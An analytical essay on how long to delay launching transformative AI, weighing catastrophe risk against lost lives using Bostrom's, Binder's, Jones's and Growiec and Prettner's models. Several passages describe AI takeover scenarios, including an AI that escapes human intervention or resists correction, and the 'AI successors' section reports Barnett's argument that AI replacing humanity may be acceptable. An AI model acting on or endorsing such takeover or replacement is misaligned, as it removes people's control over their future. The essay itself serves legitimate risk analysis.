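Surveys conflict on which kind of risk people prefer. Hammerton and colleagues, in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), asked whether the certain death of one unidentified person in a group was equivalent to an independent, equally small risk for each member. Most people preferred the certain death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of 118 participants would sacrifice one person to save the other 99 rather than give all 100 a 1% risk of death. In a later replication, however, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk.

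Keller and Sarin (1988) reported the replication in *Equity in Social Risk*. They also asked people to divide a limited amount of serum among 100 islanders. An equal division gave everyone a 10% chance of dying. Giving it all to half the islanders left that half with a 5% chance and the others with 15%. The expected number of deaths was ten either way, but 52 of the 53 participants chose the equal division, although it made large numbers of deaths more likely. Keller and Sarin concluded that both equal chances and equal outcomes affect what people consider fair.

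Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review found no aversion to catastrophe. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

The wording also affects people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When they described the options in terms of deaths, 78% of participants preferred a gamble to the certain loss of 400 people. When they described the same options in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred to save 200 people for certain. The comparison between the gamble and the massacre also describes the certain option in terms of deaths, as killing 97% of people. This wording may cause part of the revulsion, although the deliberate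 killing is probably a more important reason.

These surveys offer weak guidance for a risk to all of humanity. Most involved fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, and none offered the people taking the risk a chance to gain centuries of life. Rheinberger and Treich also describe an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that losing 200 million people would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200. A society that lost most of its people might stop functioning, and a count of deaths does not include that loss.

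Catastrophe aversion can delay the launch considerably. Suppose the planner treats a death in a launch catastrophe as twice as bad as the same person's death from ordinary causes during the wait. In the timing formula, this has the same effect as doubling the catastrophe probability at every date. The population's delay in the shared case rises from 15 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 10.3% to about 6%. If the planner treats the death as ten times as bad, the delay is about 31 years and the risk about 2%. The surveys provide no basis for choosing between these multipliers. *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) extends the idea to people who live at different times, but a planner who considers only people now alive has no reason to count the loss of later generations.

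## Counting future generations

The third assessor also counts the people who would live after today's generation has gone, so the extinction hazard (M), rather than ordinary deaths, limits the wait. Someone who dies before the launch loses the long life it might have brought, but a later launch can still benefit people born since. Only extinction would leave nobody to benefit. M is probably far lower than the average person's yearly chance of dying.

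### What delay costs the future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts with an argument for hurrying. Advanced technology could allow enormous numbers of people to live around other stars, so every year without it means fewer of those lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain 10^13 stars, and assumes that planet-sized computers powered by each star could perform 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the stars could together support 10^38 minds at once. A century's delay would then lose about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 every second.

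He gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is possible. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a one-point reduction is worth 1% of a billion years, which is 10 million years.

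On the same assumption, a year of delay loses one billionth of the future. A 0.1% chance of extinction during that year is an expected loss a million times as large. Someone who takes the impersonal view can therefore almost ignore the lost time and look only at humanity's chance of survival.

The 10 million years are an exchange rate between delay and risk, not a recommended wait. If humanity faced no other danger in the shared case and lost a billionth of its future with each year of delay, the best launch date would be about 169 years away. By then the probability of catastrophe would be about one in 100 million, and further waiting could barely reduce it.

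*Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, notes that writers often use it for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay in his paper of the same name. Concern about delay favors an earlier launch, whereas concern about extinction favors a later one.

### Binder's model

In 2021, Binder published a timing model for humanity as a whole, which Bostrom calls "minimalist". Humanity reaches a good long-term future if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds. The chance of both is

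S(t) = e^(−M·t) × (1 − p(t))

The stopping risk is M/(M + r), the same expression as for a person with a very large prize, except that humanity's hazard M replaces the personal hazard m. If M is 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure, the stopping risk in the shared case is 0.001/0.1064, or 0.94%. The catastrophe probability falls to that level after 37.7 years.

If the launch came after 38 years, humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The chance would be 88% if the launch came after 15 years, the best date for the people now alive. But waiting 38 years instead of 15 would cut the average number of today's people who reach the world after a successful launch from 6.3 billion to about 4.3 billion.

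The exact date matters even less to humanity than to one person. Any launch between about year 27 and year 55 gives a survival chance within 1% of the maximum. The assumed extinction hazard matters much more than the launch date.

| Extinction hazard per year | Stopping risk | Preferred delay | Humanity's chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 99% |
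| 0.1% | 0.94% | 38 years | 95% |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 23 years | 85% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |

At 1% a year, the planner for all generations would launch at nearly the same time as the planner for the living. People who expect the coming decades to be very dangerous for reasons other than the launch should therefore disagree less about the date, even if they prefer different planners.

Some of that danger may come from AI itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies Binder's condition to an AI laboratory that does not know how productive its safety research will be. The model separates the danger of running existing systems, which grows with time, from the danger of building a stronger one. Slower development prolongs exposure to existing systems without changing the danger of each advance. The value chosen for M in the table should therefore include the danger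 from systems already in use, and 0.1% may be too low for a world that runs near-transformative AI for decades.

When future generations count, slow safety progress favors a long wait over an immediate launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom's average person should launch at once, but humanity, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, should wait about 170 years. Waiting would raise humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 77%, though probably no one alive today would live to see the result.

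A constant hazard also means that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is. Extinction is certain in the long run without a launch, so any chance of success is better than none. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 50% chance of lasting 693 years, so waiting longer than that cannot be better than launching today at 50% risk. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* adds that permanent technological stagnation would be a loss roughly as large as extinction, even if humanity survived, because nearly all of its potential would go unused.

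Binder notes that the stopping rule can also miss safety gains that come much later. Suppose the risk stays at 10% for 20 years and then a breakthrough cuts it to 1%. Under the rule, launching today is best because next year will be no safer. Yet waiting for the breakthrough gives humanity a 97% chance of survival instead of 90%.

Binder's model treats all successful futures as equally good and leaves out futures full of suffering. It also leaves out how well people live before the launch, which a planner who cares mainly about the next century or two would have to include.

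### Why self-interested actors launch too early

A person who has a 2.5% chance of dying each year and stands to gain a very large prize stops waiting when the probability of catastrophe falls to 19%. If this person controlled the launch, humanity would have an 80% chance of survival, compared with 95% at humanity's best date. Binder points out that a government that fears destruction in a nuclear war would also launch earlier than is best for humanity. If it estimates that danger at 1% a year, it will launch at a risk of almost 9%, although most of the wars it fears would not end humanity.

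He concludes that safety researchers may increase the total risk by sharing a safety technique, because it can lower the danger enough for a self-interested actor to launch the AI while leaving it too high for humanity as a whole.

A numerical example shows how this could happen. A careful developer will be ready to launch in 30 years at a risk of 1%. A government without safety research of its own would face a 30% risk whenever it launched, and it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year before then. The government's own chance of survival is 70% if it launches now and about 73% if it waits for the careful developer, so it waits. The developer then publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 20%. Launching now would give the government an 80% chance of survival, so it launches at once, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 96% to 80%.

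The example depends on the government pre-empting a more careful launch. If one self-interested actor controls the date and safety improves steadily, that actor will launch when the risk falls to 19%, with or without the new technique. A technique that suddenly cut the risk from 25% to 17% would make the launch earlier and safer, so humanity would gain. Binder is right to say only that sharing may increase the risk, because the effect depends on who would otherwise launch and how careful they would be.

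Self-interest can also favour a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states and finds that pausing becomes a selfish state's best response above a certain probability of catastrophe. The paper's estimate of the risk is 15%. If that risk fell by 10% a year, the government with the 1% hazard would still want to wait, while the average person would want to launch. This result is compatible with Binder's model, because selfish states can agree to a pause while the danger is high but will want to end it too soon from humanity's point of view.

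### The discount rate of a person and of a society

Growiec and Prettner reach the same distinction between m and M by asking how much weight people with no pure time preference should give to the future.

A selfish person will enjoy life 50 years from now only if they have not died of ordinary causes and humanity still exists. It makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. If the annual risk of dying of ordinary causes (m) is 2.5% and the annual risk of human extinction (M) is 0.1%, their chance of surviving 50 years is (0.975 × 0.999)^50, or about 27%.

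A planner for a constant population also counts people who are not yet born. Of every 100 people alive today, about 28 will still be alive in 50 years, but 72 others will have replaced those who died, and the planner counts the welfare of all 100. Only extinction would leave no one to count, so the planner discounts by M alone and gives welfare 50 years from now a weight of 0.999^50, or about 95%.

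If everyone's mortality hazard doubled and births rose to offset the extra deaths, the planner's weight would stay at 95%, while the selfish person's would fall to about 7%. Parents who care as much about their descendants as about themselves reason like the planner, as long as the family stays the same size.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a family that evaluates the future by how many of its genes survive. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully replace one death. If we represent this by halving the effect of births in the exponent of the discount factor, the weight after 50 years is about 51%, between the selfish person's weight and the planner's.

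The planner's result changes if the population grows. With growth of 1% a year, there would be 64% more people in 50 years, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would give that year a weight of 156%. Because the population grows faster than the extinction hazard lowers the chance of reaching each later year, the expected total is infinite and can't be used to rank dates. A planner who cares about average welfare avoids this problem and keeps the weight of 95%.

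Their separate formula for the welfare of all humanity reaches the rate M only in the long run. They attribute this to extinction cutting lives short. A simpler reason is that the formula adds as many newborns each year as there were people at the start, so the number alive keeps rising for decades until deaths match births. A planner whose population is constant from the first year can use M throughout.

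### Does fear of extinction weaken the will to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, and that impatient people invest less in preventing it. They see this as one reason societies neglect climate change, pandemics and dangerous AI.

The first half of the argument is correct within their model. If the planner's estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1%, the weight on welfare 50 years ahead falls from 95% to about 61% of the weight on welfare today. A sea wall that will protect a city in 50 years then loses more than a third of its present value, because it is more likely that nobody will be there to protect.

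Investments that reduce the extinction hazard need a separate test. With constant welfare and a constant annual hazard M, humanity can expect to last 1/M years, which is 1,000 years if M is 0.1% and 100 years if M is 1%. A selfish person can expect to live 1/(m + M) years. The table shows how many expected years humanity and a selfish person would each gain from three measures.

| Measure | Planner, M = 0.1% | Planner, M = 1% | Selfish person, M = 0.1% | Selfish person, M = 1% |
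|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extinction hazard for one year | 1 year | 1 year | 14 days | 3.4 months |
| Halve it permanently | 1,000 years | 100 years | 0.8 years | 4.8 years |
| Cut it permanently to 0.01% | 9,000 years | 9,900 years | 1.4 years | 11.3 years |

The paradox appears when the planner can only halve the hazard. Humanity would still not last long in the more dangerous world, so the planner gains a tenth as much there as in the safer one. If the planner can instead remove the hazard for one year, the gain is the same in both worlds, because a higher hazard makes the protection more useful but shortens the future it protects, and the two effects cancel out. If the planner can bring the hazard down to a fixed low level, the gain is larger in the more dangerous world.

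*Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a forum post about the value of preventing extinction, describes the same two effects. Higher risk makes prevention more useful but makes later centuries less likely to arrive, so the value of prevention rises only modestly. That value becomes overwhelming if the future improves quickly and humanity can remove most of the danger.

The paradox disappears for the selfish person, who gains more from every measure when the hazard is higher. Ordinary mortality already limits their remaining life so much that a little more extinction risk hardly shortens it. The paradox is strongest for a patient planner who cares about all generations, and few governments behave like one, which makes it harder to explain real societies' inaction by the paradox.

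The size of the effect is another problem. Adding 0.9 percentage points to the discount rate is a large change for a planner who started at 0.1%, but small compared with the 5% that macroeconomic models often use, and trivial compared with the 33% found in experiments. If actual governments are that impatient, fear of extinction can explain little of their neglect.

How long to delay a launch depends on which danger people fear. A higher extinction hazard from other causes shortens the planner's preferred delay, from 38 years at 0.1% to 17 at 1%, because a successful launch would supposedly end that danger. Fear of the launch itself lengthens the delay. If a launch today had an 80% chance of catastrophe instead of 50%, humanity should wait another four or five years. Growiec and Prettner allow for this case by making an exception for measures that people expect to work, such as a pause in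 dangerous AI development. Their paradox is therefore a poor argument against warning people about AI if the warning comes with a measure people believe in.

### AI successors

The models so far assume that a catastrophe leaves the future empty, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral viewpoint. He would respect the preferences of an advanced AI even if he strongly disagreed with its values, as he does with many humans.

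In a longer forum debate, he argues that an asteroid could destroy all complex life and with it every future civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity could fill the universe with minds capable of welfare. He compares this replacement to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next. He still considers the death of everyone now alive a disaster, but a disaster for those people, who also have the most to gain from faster medicine. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarians should reject.

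The timing model can include this possibility by letting v be the value of a future run by AI successors, as a share of the value of a successful human future. A catastrophe then destroys only 1 − v of the future's value, and the stopping risk becomes M/(M + r) divided by 1 − v. If v is 50%, the preferred delay falls from 38 years to 31. If v is 90%, the delay is 16 years, about the same as for people now alive. The planner should launch today only if v is above 98%.

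So the objection has to be very strong to remove the case for waiting. A planner who thinks there is a 20% chance that the successors would have no experiences, and that their future would otherwise be as good as ours, should use a v of 80% and wait about 22 years. If the successors' future might contain more suffering than happiness, v could be negative, which would make the wait longer than 38 years.

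Barnett replies that an AI civilisation could also turn out to be much better than a human one. If the better and worse possibilities average out to the human level, the average v is 100%, and the planner has no reason to fear replacement. His critics deny that they do. One objects that he gives no evidence that the two civilisations are comparable, and then shifts the burden of proof by calling doubt speciesist. Another argues that people share genes and culture with their descendants, so future humans are much more likely than AIs to care about what we care about.

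Barnett answers that people will shape AIs too, through the data and methods used to train them. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines an AI with random goals. But in this scenario, training failed badly enough for the AI to kill everyone, which is some evidence that its values are not close to ours. An impartial utilitarian might not mind the difference itself, but would still need a reason to think that this AI would create beings with good lives.

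Barnett also offers a thought experiment. In one world, everyone alive enjoys another 100 years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but the people already alive also have much better lives in that world. The example shows that people care about more than the survival of the species, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

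### Doubts about the far future

The preferred launch date depends little on the enormous numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. Humanity may never settle other stars, and nobody can say whether it would fill them with happy people. But even if humanity lasted only 10,000 years after a successful launch, with no more people and no better lives than today, the preferred delay would be 39 years instead of 38. The planner wants to protect any future that is much longer than the wait, whether it contains trillions of people or far fewer.

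Doubts about the danger from AI have a larger effect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists, who treat improving the long-term future as a moral priority, consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. If the arguments for that danger are weak, the case for longtermism is weaker too, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important. In the shared case, if the probability of catastrophe today were 5% instead of 50%, the planner's delay would shorten to about 16 years. At 1%, the planner should wait only seven months.

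The least certain assumption may be that a delay has a predictable effect. A rate of safety progress observed over a few years may not last for four decades, and M could change several times before the launch. Someone who has no idea whether waiting would help or harm can't get a date from the formula, however much they care about future generations.

### People who may never exist

A person-affecting view rejects extending moral concern from living people to possible ones. Bostrom (2003) gives a reason why future people count for little on this view. Different policies lead different people to meet and have children at different times, so each policy produces its own set of future people. Our choice makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off, since under another policy that person would not exist.

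He argues that if nobody alive at the time of writing could live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would mean that the six billion people then living would lose about 40 years each. That would be a disaster on a scale similar to world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. But he thinks it unwise to put the chance that some of those people will survive long enough below 1%. Even a 1% chance of an astronomically long and good life could be enormously valuable, if additional years and abilities don't soon lose their value.

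Someone who holds this view therefore wants to keep both humanity and today's people alive, and has to balance speed against safety. An impersonal utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when they conflict. Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view for future work.

One forum participant calculated how a ten-year pause would affect people alive today if it cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die during the pause, while the lower risk would save about 82 million lives on average. On these figures, someone who holds the person-affecting view would clearly reject the pause. A planner who counts all generations would be almost indifferent, because an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year would add about one percentage point of risk over the decade, offsetting the reduction. Such a planner would favour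 a delay only if it reduced the risk by more than the waiting added.

Some defenders of the person-affecting view find it morally unacceptable that the interests of eight billion living people would hardly matter if 10^23 possible people each counted as much as a living person. This complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't require giving possible people no weight. A planner could give equal weight to the share of living people who reach the world after a successful launch and to humanity's chance of getting there. In the shared case, this planner should wait about 19 years. That is closer to the 15-year wait that is best for living people than to the 38-year wait that is best when all generations count, because deaths among the living accumulate much faster than the extinction hazard. Equal weighting is a compromise, though, and no calculation shows that it is right.

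### Valuing future generations less

A society can also count future people but give their welfare less weight because it comes later. Bostrom says that utilitarians commonly consider this inappropriate, although he thinks his conclusion would survive "some degree" of discounting. At 1% a year, a person's welfare in 500 years counts for less than one hundredth as much as the same welfare today, which is hard to justify to that person. But Growiec and Prettner cite evidence that people give more weight to those alive today than to later generations, and a planner who must follow public preferences can't simply ignore this. Economists also discount because they expect later generations to be richer, but that reason applies to money rather than welfare.

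The social discount rate enters the timing formula in the same way as personal impatience. The delays below are for the shared case, in which the extinction hazard is 0.1% before launch and zero after a successful launch, and the population is constant.

| Social discount rate | Life after the launch is no better | Twice as good | Better without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 years | 38 years | 38 years |
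| 1% | 39 years | 22 years | 16 years |
| 3% | 40 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 41 years | 10 years | 4 years |

Discounting hardly matters if life gets no better, but even a 1% rate cuts the delay by more than half if life gets much better. Each year of waiting then loses about 1% of the value of the future, rather than the one-billionth in Bostrom's undiscounted example, so his conclusion holds only if the discount rate is very low.

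Discounting also narrows the gap between the two planners' waiting times. At 3% a year, with life twice as good after the launch, the planner for the living waits about 10 years instead of 15, and the planner for all generations waits about 14 instead of 38. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from generations so distant that a 3% discount rate gives them almost no weight.

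## How economic growth models rank the options

So far, a single ratio, such as "twice as good", has represented how much better life might be after a launch. Economic growth models replace this guess with consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services in a year, and a function that converts consumption into welfare. A social planner then weighs the welfare gained from faster growth against the risk of human extinction.

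### How long to run a risky AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. (The numbers here come from the working paper, and a journal version followed in 2024.) The planner chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the new, higher amount forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

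e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c0 × e^(gT)

Here u(c) is the welfare from a year of life with consumption c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI for one more year costs δ × u(c) in expected welfare, because everyone may die. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to welfare, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, which means that

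u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side of the rule is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The rule doesn't depend on the planner's discount rate or the size of the population, since each multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

If the AI brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. The planner switches the AI on and runs it until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on.

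A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer because each extra dollar adds less to their welfare. How quickly this happens depends on risk aversion over consumption, γ. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ is 1

This is the risk-aversion formula from the lifespan calculations with a constant added, applied to consumption within a year instead of the length of a life. A person can therefore consistently have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years of life. The constant ū sets how much better life is than death. The following results are for 10% growth and 1% risk, with today's consumption set to 1 and ū chosen so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

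| γ | Value of a year of life at consumption c | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2.4% |

When γ is 2, for example, 7c − 1 has to reach 10, so c has to reach 11/7, or 1.57. At 10% growth a year, c reaches this level in 4.5 years. The results match those in Jones's paper, which rounds the last column to 33%, 4% and 2%.

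Poor people should accept more risk for the same growth. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and they should switch on an AI that brings 10% growth at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse the same AI if the yearly risk is above about 0.8%. Bostrom's view that the poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch therefore holds for consumption as well as for health, if the growth reaches them.

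The simple model exaggerates the case for running the AI, because consumption stops growing once the planner switches it off. A forum post that extends the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after that point. In the case where this change matters most, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

### Why unlimited consumption is worth so little

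With a γ of 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better. If the alternative were today's consumption forever, the planner should accept a risk of at most one in seven (14.3%) for unlimited consumption.

Jones's fuller model lowers this limit to 7.1%, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same improvement safely. With a γ of 3, the limit is 2.6%. With a γ of 1 or less, welfare has no upper bound, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists usually choose a γ above 1.

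Most estimates of γ also lie above 1, but they come from choices between ordinary levels of consumption. Nobody has observed how much a person gains from being a million times richer, or from goods that don't exist yet. The ceiling of 7 is therefore an extrapolation, like the value of a 1,400-year life. It still seems more believable than a function that lets a large enough fortune justify almost any chance of killing everyone.

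### Longer lives change the answer

The fuller model treats the launch as a single gamble, as the timing models do. The planner either launches now and accepts a one-time risk of extinction, or never launches. Without a launch, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year.

The planner adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive in each year. If γ is 2, the total per person alive today is

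7/d − 1/(d + g)

where g is the growth rate and d is the pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Jones sets d at 2% without a launch. If the AI halves mortality to 0.5% a year, d falls to 1.5%.

| What a successful launch brings | Total welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No launch | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
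| Half the mortality, with ordinary growth | 438 | 25.8% |
| Half the mortality and 10% growth | 458 | 29.0% |
| Half the mortality and unlimited consumption | 467 | 30.4% |

The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of 325 to the total in that row. Longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does. Halving mortality justifies a risk of more than 25% even if growth doesn't speed up, while unlimited consumption alone justifies only 7.1%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live. Apart from discounting, each additional year of life is worth as much as the one before, whereas additional consumption soon adds very little.

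These limits are break-even risks, like the selfish person's 97%. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if the risk can fall. Applying his assumptions to the shared case also gives the planner's preferred delay. The table assumes that a successful launch brings 10% growth.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, same mortality | Highest acceptable risk, half the mortality | Preferred delay, same mortality | Preferred delay, half the mortality |
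|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 21 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 62 years | 23 years |

If the launch brings only wealth, a cautious planner waits several decades, because ordinary growth is already making people richer and a few more years' delay makes little difference. If the launch also halves mortality, the planner waits 16 to 23 years, and risk aversion over consumption hardly affects the date.

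With larger medical gains, the planner's ranking becomes almost the same as the ageing person's. If γ is 2 and a successful launch lowers the yearly chance of dying to one in 1,400, the highest acceptable risk is about 50% and the preferred delay is 17 years. If the planner also stops discounting, ignores future births and starts from Bostrom's mortality of one in 40, the figures become 97.4% and 9.3 years, compared with 97.1% and 9.4 years for the selfish person. Adding economic growth to that person's calculation changes almost nothing.

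### Do longer lives add people or replace them?

Lower mortality matters so much in Jones's model because the planner counts future people and the birth rate stays the same. When fewer people die, the population grows faster, and the planner adds up the welfare of more people.

If births fell by as much as deaths, the population would grow no faster than before, and lower mortality would add nothing to the planner's total. This planner values one person who lives for 200 years the same as two who live for 100 years each, one after the other. With a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk would return to 4.9% and the preferred delay to 41 years. A planner who counts only people already alive would still see a large gain, because those people would live longer.

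The same assumption produces Jones's most surprising result, which appears when he lowers the discount rate so that the distant future counts for more. With a γ of 2 and unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, as one might expect when the planner has more to lose. But if the launch halves mortality, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. At this discount rate, d is 0.55% without a launch and 0.05% with one, so the growing population makes the future after a launch about 11 times as valuable as the future without one.

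Jones gives another example to show that endless population growth isn't essential. In it, the same number of people are born each year, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the number of people alive, so the planner should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. The example still assumes that longer lives don't reduce births. Like the other break-even risks, the 50% applies only if there is no safer date to wait for.

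### From 29% to 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first circulated in 2025, reach a far more cautious result. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. They break it into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over important decisions so that people can no longer intervene (p2), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p3), and that goals which were good at first later go wrong and the AI resists correction (p4). Then

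p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If each of the four parts is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. The paper's own values for the parts are only illustrations. It also links its scenarios to published guesses of p(doom), which range from under 0.01% to over 95%.

Growth also differs among the good outcomes. If transformative AI never arrives, growth continues much as before. If it arrives and people stay in charge, growth is faster, but slow human decisions limit it. Only an AI that takes over and remains on humanity's side brings what the paper calls "cornucopia", with growth of perhaps 20% to 30% a year. The welfare calculations compare the gamble of an AI takeover with 1.75% growth and no takeover, so they leave out a middle option that many people would prefer, in which people keep control and still gain much of the wealth.

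An AI with bad goals might harm people without being hostile, by pursuing something unrelated to them and taking the energy they need. It might also promote a version of human welfare that omits something essential, such as breathable air, or includes something deadly, such as an addictive drug. Other dangers take longer to appear. Pollution or social breakdown could build up as the economy grows, or the AI could stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

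In the paper's main case, the planner discounts at 3% a year, the AI brings 30% growth, and risk aversion over consumption is 1.5. The planner should launch the AI only if the probability of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and later discussion give 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but came later, the planner should launch only if humanity had at least 196 years left. If the yearly risk of extinction kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never launch.

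The discount rate affects the tolerable risk differently depending on risk aversion. The table is for immediate extinction and 30% growth.

| Yearly discount rate | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 1.5 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69.3% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

The paper says that more patient planners tolerate a higher risk, but in its results this is true only when welfare has no upper bound. Wealth then keeps adding to welfare forever, so a patient planner gives great weight to the distant years, when faster growth has made the largest difference. If welfare has an upper bound, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to it. A patient planner then gains little by getting there sooner and loses a long future if everyone dies, so the most patient planner accepts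 the least risk.

The tolerable risks are well under 1% largely because of how the paper values life. Unlike Jones, it doesn't adjust the welfare function to match what people pay for safety. Its results are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 units, with life no better than death at one unit. If the units are dollars, life on two dollars a year is worth living, and someone with $47,000 a year is within half a percent of the highest possible welfare. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or around $20 million. Jones values it at six years of consumption, or $250,000.

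Using Jones's value of life and leaving the rest of the main case unchanged raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. In the shared case, the preferred delay falls from 67 years to about 25. The conclusion that almost no risk is tolerable therefore depends on a value of life that hardly anyone's behaviour supports. The model also leaves out any reduction in ordinary mortality, which is an old person's main reason to want transformative AI sooner.

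Growiec and Prettner's argument for more spending on safety relies less on this assumption, because they use a risk aversion of 1, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. A planner who cares about the long run would accept this because, when consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% of it leaves people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. The early years would still be very hard, since people would start with an eighth of today's consumption.

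### Can faster growth be safer?

Both models compare a risky AI with an alternative that has no extinction risk. But stopping technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress can lower the total chance of a catastrophe, even if it raises the danger for a while.

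In their simplest model, the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means humanity spends less time at each level of risk. If humanity, at the present pace, would spend a century at a level with a 0.5% yearly risk and be safe afterwards, it has about a 61% chance of surviving. At twice the pace, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 78%.

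This works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of progress changes only its date. Stopping progress at a dangerous level wouldn't prevent the catastrophe either.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the danger to fall. In a second model, new technology always adds to the danger, but a planner can reduce it by giving up consumption, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. When people are poor, they need the consumption and accept the risk. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less and a year of life is worth more, as in Jones's model, so the planner gives up a larger share of consumption for safety. If welfare levels off fast enough as consumption rises, the danger first increases and then declines, a pattern economists call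 a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to be more careful now.

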